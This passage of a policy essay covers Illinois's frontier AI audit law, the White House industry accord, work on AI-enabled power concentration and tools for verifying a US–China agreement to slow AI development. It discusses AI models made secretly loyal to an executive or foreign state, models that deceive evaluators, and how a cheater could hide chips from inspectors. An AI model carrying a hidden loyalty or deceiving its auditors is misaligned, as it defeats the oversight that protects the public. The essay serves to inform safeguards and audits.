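Illinois has the strongest of the three. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act requires developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a compliance audit, meaning the auditor checks whether the company follows the rules, including its own published safety framework.

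The framework must address catastrophic risk, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Illinois modelled much of its law on California's SB 53, which defines such a risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A violent coup might qualify, but a takeover through persuasion and rigged advice probably wouldn't. A company could therefore pass its audit without anyone looking for a hidden loyalty. Campaigners could try to persuade companies to promise such a search in their frameworks, which would give auditors a reason to check that it happened.

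Other parts of the Illinois law may be more useful than its general purpose suggests. It protects employees who report safety concerns, and they may be the only people able to notice a plot. It also gives auditors access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026), the kind of access that the successful teams in Anthropic's challenge needed. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, compared with 15 days in California (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

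Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The higher penalty is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which the audit duty starts. A fine of that size might persuade a company to hire an auditor, but it wouldn't deter someone who expected to control the government within a month. The law therefore helps only if an auditor or employee discovers a plot early. The audits don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

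CIO Dive reported that on 9 September California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* also lists the registry bill as becoming law that day. But SB 53 doesn't require developers of the most advanced models to have an audit, and a California State Assembly analysis of an early version of AB 1405 says it covered only audits that a state statute requires. If that limit survived, the registry will do little about advanced AI until California requires such audits. State officials expected the early version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

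The White House accord covers the leading companies directly but is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September. Each company promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and an independent board committee. The companies didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each can choose its own.

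The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and its general aim is for companies to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). That aim is poor protection against a model secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, because the model would be behaving as he intended. The board committee is more relevant because it could restrain him, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

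Trump said the companies understood "that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will one day become law, but even then they would restrain only companies, not a president who wants AI soldiers loyal to himself.

*New 80k problem profile* reports that some people who work on power concentration worry mostly about the head of an AI laboratory, and others about a head of state. This difference matters for the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that two legislators have drafted. According to DLA Piper, the bill would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. That would help against a rogue laboratory head, but an administration planning its own seizure of power could license only auditors it trusted to stay quiet. A state attorney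 general who doesn't answer to the president is a useful safeguard against this.

### A few dozen people

80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time. These organisations include Forethought and Formation Research, which was still hiring its founding team when it published *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*. Formation Research's founder, Alfie Lamerton, built the first test models with secret loyalties, with help from Davidson. Joe Kwon, who used to work with Forethought, is now at Guidelight AI Standards, according to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*. The same few people recur across this work, which also suggests that the field is small.

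There seems to be no public total for grants to this work. If it employs the equivalent of 30 full-time people at $200,000 each, it costs about $6 million a year, and another $1 million would increase its funding by 17 percent. The same amount would increase funding for American backchannel diplomacy by a larger percentage, but would add about 0.06 percent to the nearly $1.8 billion that the main AI safety donors expected to give in 2026.

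A comparison of staff numbers also favours this work. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. If we reuse the invented risks from earlier, 6 points for misalignment and 2 for power concentration, and again assume that a 1 percent increase in staff always brings the same proportional progress, an extra person would reduce risk about 11 times as much by working on power concentration as on alignment.

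The result depends heavily on who counts as working on the problem. Security engineers at AI companies make models harder to tamper with, constitutional lawyers defend limits on presidential power, and alignment researchers develop methods that could also find hidden loyalties in models. If the count is 300 people, the elevenfold advantage almost disappears. 80,000 Hours itself advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because the field is so new and badly executed plans could backfire. The field's small size may mean that early progress is easy, or that few people know what to do.

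### What a foreign threat does to domestic checks

Fear of a foreign enemy can lead people to stop asking questions. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman was investigating waste in American war spending when Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to leave alone one plant, which belonged to the Manhattan Project. Truman learned about the atomic bomb only after he became president in 1945. A modern AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project could keep Congress equally uninformed.

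An AI-enabled seizure of power could need far fewer people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and AI workers could replace many of their modern equivalents. That would leave fewer people who might leak information or refuse to take part. However, most of the 130,000 didn't know what they were building, so their numbers were only a weak check on the project.

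An invented scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how a foreign threat can repeatedly serve as an excuse. The American government, afraid that China will overtake it, puts all AI development under a secret council and gives one company three of the nine seats. When the president later tries to block that company's merger with a rival, the council's models forecast that China will pull ahead, and he drops the idea. The justification for each step resembles arguments that governments already make, though the scenario isn't evidence that these events will happen.

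Better relations with Beijing would weaken those arguments but wouldn't remove the danger. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government secretly collected records of its citizens' phone calls, and it cited terrorism, not a rival power, as the reason. If rivalry causes 30 percent of the 2 points of risk from power concentration, as in the earlier example, diplomats can act on only 0.6 points. Domestic checks can act on all the risk that arises at home, whatever its cause. If all 2 points arose at home, checks that cut the risk by 3 percent would remove 0.06 points, as much as the hypothetical alignment project. Diplomats would have to cut rivalry by 10 percent to reduce the risk from power concentration by the same amount, although a 2 percent cut would be enough if its effects on misalignment and misuse also counted.

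Illinois legislators required audits without needing Beijing's consent. But American checks don't limit power inside China, where the Communist Party already controls the army and the courts. An American settlement with Beijing probably wouldn't limit it either, and could weaken the outside check that rivalry places on both governments.

### Would checks slow a democracy down?

Checks take time, and an authoritarian rival may have fewer of them. If an American general needs three approvals before using an AI system and a Chinese general needs one, the Chinese general may act first. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world could reasonably fear that checks on a democracy's leaders will slow the country down and leave it under foreign control.

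Most of the proposed checks would take much less time than this suggests. A company can keep training models while an auditor examines its logs, and even a two-week halt would use up little of a six-month lead. Requiring approvals during an attack is a bigger problem, because minutes matter. A government could let commanders defend its networks without prior approval and explain their actions to inspectors afterwards, but require several approvals before anyone uses military AI inside the country. Under that rule, Yoon would have needed several approvals to send robots to the parliament.

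Audits can also protect a democracy from its rival, which should matter even to officials who care only about beating China. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. A Chinese agent could make an AI system secretly loyal to Beijing, just as an executive could make one loyal to himself, and American officials might not notice. A government that skipped audits to save time could therefore end up with an army that obeys its enemy.

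The objection is strongest against giving more institutions their own access to the best models, because each added institution gives spies another way to reach them. Outside auditors add some risk too, although in Illinois they must follow the developer's security rules. A government that is very worried about China could therefore begin with audits and joint approval, which don't require more copies of the model, and give separate access only to institutions that can protect the model.

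## Verification tools for an agreement to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, three weeks after the governor of Illinois signed the state's audit law, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

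In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, as thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, according to thezvi. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

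The most important verification tools would let rivals check each other's compliance, and building them is both direct work on AI risks and a way to ease rivalry. In the harsher version of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Good inspections might raise that estimate from 40 to 70 percent, even if the two governments disliked each other as much as before.

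### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that companies should now improve their models more slowly. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, but now gave two reasons to slow down: the Hugging Face break-in and the growing use of AI to build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

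His first step is for every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law would prevent such an agreement. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels for the agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

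*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law that would include speed limits. By then Anthropic had begun working with its embedded evaluators.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected a slowdown within days, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China led in AI, according to The New Indian Express. Both men assume that the winner gains an enormous and lasting advantage, and a deal is hardest to reach under that assumption.

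Other American critics worry about who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from a company that is ahead and preparing to sell shares.

China's Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding the country back, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. Xiao Qian, of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. China's foreign ministry urged everyone to stop "fear-mongering and confrontation".

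The Chinese suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping its chip controls, so Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind. But Chinese officials recognise some of the same dangers. Official Chinese guidance now names recursive self-improvement and models that deceive their evaluators, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. However, China's rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing place inside laboratories, so Amodei's first step has no Chinese counterpart yet.

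### Declaring and counting chips

If both governments overcame these objections and banned training runs above a certain amount of computing, each would first declare how many AI chips it had and where they were. Inspectors would then count the chips and check each one's unique identifier against the declaration, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes.

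Counting declared chips can reveal that some are missing, but it can't detect undeclared chips, which might have been smuggled in or made in a secret factory. Records from the companies that supply data centres could expose some hidden sites, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Inspectors could also track new chips from the factory to the scrapyard, but millions were already in use before anyone had a reason to register them.

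A rival would learn from the declaration how much computing power a country has and where it is, which would help anyone planning sabotage. States might therefore declare only totals to each other and let a neutral body hold the addresses. Counting is still the most mature of the methods because it needs little new technology.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre could look for altered chips and install cameras to record anyone moving chips or tampering with the monitoring equipment. They could also compare the building's electricity use with what its declared chips should need.

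If a data center has 100,000 chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, it should draw about 150 megawatts. A reading of 180 megawatts would suggest 20,000 extra chips or a very inefficient cooling system. If the measurement could be wrong by 5 percent, the owner could run 5,000 extra chips without being detected.

These checks miss buildings that inspectors don't know about and reveal little about what the chips are doing. They also expose a site's layout and security to the other side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that it may be fairly easy to check that a site is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but harder to check for the much stronger security that model weights need. The equipment mostly exists, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material doesn't go into weapons, has decades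 of experience with cameras and design checks. But AI companies have never hosted a rival government's inspectors, and they might resist.

### Confirming what the chips computed

A state could declare every chip and still use some for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would need to tell training apart from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. Patterns in power use may help. Devices that measure traffic on the network cables might also help, because chips that train a model together usually exchange far more data than chips that serve users.

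In a more exact method, the owner keeps a log of all the work the chips do. Inspectors choose pieces of that work at random and run them again on a computer that both sides trust. If the owner had falsified 1 percent of the pieces, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. The method requires a complete log, and repeated runs of the same work have to give closely matching results.

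Modern training makes verification harder because in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers and much less learning from them, so a training run can look like a model answering customers' requests. The New Indian Express concludes that nobody can see a rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre. That is probably true of monitoring by satellite or electricity meter, but inspectors with access to logs could learn much more.

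Logs could also reveal a model's size, design and training methods. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (amodo) suggests that the two sides agree on a short list of claims to check and withhold everything else, including weights and data. Tsinghua researcher Dong Ting writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing weights or data. However, proving months of training on 100,000 chips this way takes far more computation than proving a short calculation, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes secure methods of checking chip use as nascent.

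Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that owners switch off any chips that inspectors can't yet monitor well enough, and that inspectors confirm the chips stay off. The proposal is part of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Switching chips off would work with today's technology, but it would also shut down legitimate businesses. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Oxford researchers, is more hopeful. It concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

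### Interviewing and protecting insiders

An engineer may know about a secret site or a falsified log that no instrument has detected. Whistleblowers are especially useful for exposing training that a cheater has spread over many small sites, because their reports don't depend on anyone finding a large building.

A government can limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and even an honest engineer may be too frightened to talk to foreign inspectors. A Chinese employee who passed them information could face prosecution for espionage, and so could an American with a security clearance. When the UN Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq in 2002, it let them interview scientists outside the country and bring the scientists' families out too. An AI treaty could include the same right, although neither Washington nor Beijing would accept it easily.

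An insider interviewed about a forbidden training run might also reveal a training method worth billions of dollars, and an intelligence service could use the interview to recruit a spy. Employees who report to a rival government have almost no legal protection, although laws protecting those who report to their own government are fairly mature. Insiders may come forward very late, as Pasechnik did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

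If each of the four methods had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a forbidden run, the run would escape all of them about 6 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a government that hides its chips will usually also hide the building and choose its staff carefully.

### How many hidden chips would a cheater need?

The answer depends on the size of the forbidden run, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed the run actually achieves, and the time available:

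Chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per second × share achieved × seconds)

Suppose the agreement bans runs above 10²⁷ operations. An H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a run achieves 40 percent of that speed, reaching the limit would take about 29 million chip-days. The last column below shows the case where better algorithms later let a developer build an equally capable model with a quarter of the computing.

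| Time to finish | Hidden chips for 10²⁷ operations | Hidden chips after better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 322,000 | 80,000 |
| 180 days | 161,000 | 40,000 |
| One year | 79,000 | 20,000 |
| Two years | 40,000 | 10,000 |

At 1.5 kilowatts each, 161,000 chips would draw about 240 megawatts. A single site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites. Twenty sites of 12 megawatts would look much more like ordinary data centres, but the chips would have to work together over long distances. If that halved the chips' effective speed, the cheater would need 322,000 chips to finish in 180 days.

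The same arithmetic shows how accurate inspectors have to be. If a country had two million such chips and inspectors missed 5 percent of them, those 100,000 chips could finish the run in about 290 days. To make it take at least two years, inspectors would have to account for 98 percent of the chips. Once algorithms had improved fourfold, they would have to account for 99.5 percent, unless the two sides lowered the limit. Chips in transit also matter, because the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong could finish the original run in 48 days.

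Inspectors need to find only enough hidden chips to expose the training run before it ends. The IAEA works on a similar principle, treating 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aiming to detect the loss of that much ready-to-use plutonium within a month. For AI, even if inspectors checked only every three months, a cheater using 100,000 chips would be less than a third of the way through the run by the next check. But the other side would still need a response ready, such as resuming its own training.

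### What rivals can build together

Each side will trust a monitoring device more if it helped design the device. Bucknall and colleagues examine four dangers that such cooperation might pose: it might advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm.

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" suggests that researching verification and drafting shared protocols are less risky than joint testing of models or shared infrastructure. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used probably doesn't make any model more capable. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so a common definition of an AI incident would reveal little. Testing is harder to share because techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities can also improve the model. Either side could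 use shared computers for harmful projects as well as safety research.

Verification research carries risks. Work on monitoring hardware could expose weaknesses in a country's chips, and a dishonest partner could build in a "verification backdoor" that made forbidden work look legal. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This protects software better than hardware, because few people can examine the inside of a chip.

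This kind of cooperation has a Cold War precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate didn't approve it for years, partly because of doubts about measuring the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. The treaty came into force in 1990.

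An AI version could start with a small, unimportant training run in each country. On 24 November, three days before the official AI session was due, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers. It covers how to turn broad goals into claims that each side can check, and how the two countries could develop trusted methods together. Shih and colleagues warn that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

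More inspection doesn't always make agreement easier. In early 1963, according to *Proving the Negative* in War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year of suspected nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Inspections would have helped to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but they also offered chances to spy. The two countries gave up on a complete ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative* argues that the problem is worse for AI, because better analysis lets inspectors detect more cheating but also infer more secrets from the same data.

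### Preparing before leaders want a deal

Verification tools have little effect on an international race unless leaders want an agreement, but starting to build them only then may be too late. If the tools take three years to build and a frightening accident makes both governments willing to sign an agreement for only one year, engineers who start after the accident will not finish in time.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that both governments will want a deal in time, and that having tools ready would then raise the chance of a lasting one from 20 to 50 percent. If a lasting deal removed a third of the invented 6 points of misalignment risk, the tools would reduce the risk by an expected 0.2 × 0.3 × 2, or 0.12 points. To match that, the same money spent on alignment research would have to cut misalignment risk by 2 percent. If the chance that both governments will want a deal is only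 5 percent, a 0.5 percent cut would be enough. These figures are for the complete set of tools, so a single project would account for only part of the reduction.

The field of verification research looks small. There seems to be no public total for its spending, but some of the same people keep appearing in it. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, for example, helped write both Bucknall and colleagues' paper and the new US–China one. The main US federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Another $1 million would make a big difference in such a small field, but the hardest work needs chip designers and cryptographers, whom AI companies can pay much more.

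Some of these tools would be useful even without a treaty. A tamper-proof training log would help an Illinois auditor check a company's claims, and might help investigators identify who planted a secret loyalty in a model. A UN science brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), points out that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks, and lists whistleblower protection among verification methods. Proposals for purely American rules, such as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would also need a way to tell whether a company had exceeded a limit.

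That is partly why people who doubt the case for slowing down can still support this work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they still recommend speeding up verification technology, alongside measures to extend the American lead over China.

### If no deal comes

A sceptic can reply that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. Even people who want to build these tools disagree about how much the tools would change leaders' minds, as nacicankaya admits in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. A model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, helps show when they might. If both states prefer to pause but each fears the other will cheat, verification reassures them. If both would race anyway, it changes nothing.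 If only the trailing state wants to cheat, inspectors can catch it but can't give it a reason to sign an agreement.

Trump and Bessent's remarks suggest that Washington is currently closer to racing, but positions can change. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A first agreement could also be much smaller than a cap on training. War on the Rocks considers one under which each side only has to declare its largest training runs, so that neither is taken by surprise. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a flexible set of arrangements to emerge over at least one to two years, rather than a single treaty.

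### If the tools enable surveillance

Equipment that shows inspectors how people use AI chips could also help a government watch a newspaper or an opposition party. A remote switch meant to stop illegal training runs could shut down a political opponent's computers. An international body with the power to turn off data centres would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to control AI.

The danger is much smaller if monitoring covers only large groups of specialised chips and records how much training they do, not what users ask. Designers could also avoid remote switches and require both sides' approval before anyone opens detailed records. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that checks on AI chips would fail if developers could train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. Governments might then want to monitor home computers. A treaty could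 rule that out in advance, but some illegal training might then go undetected.
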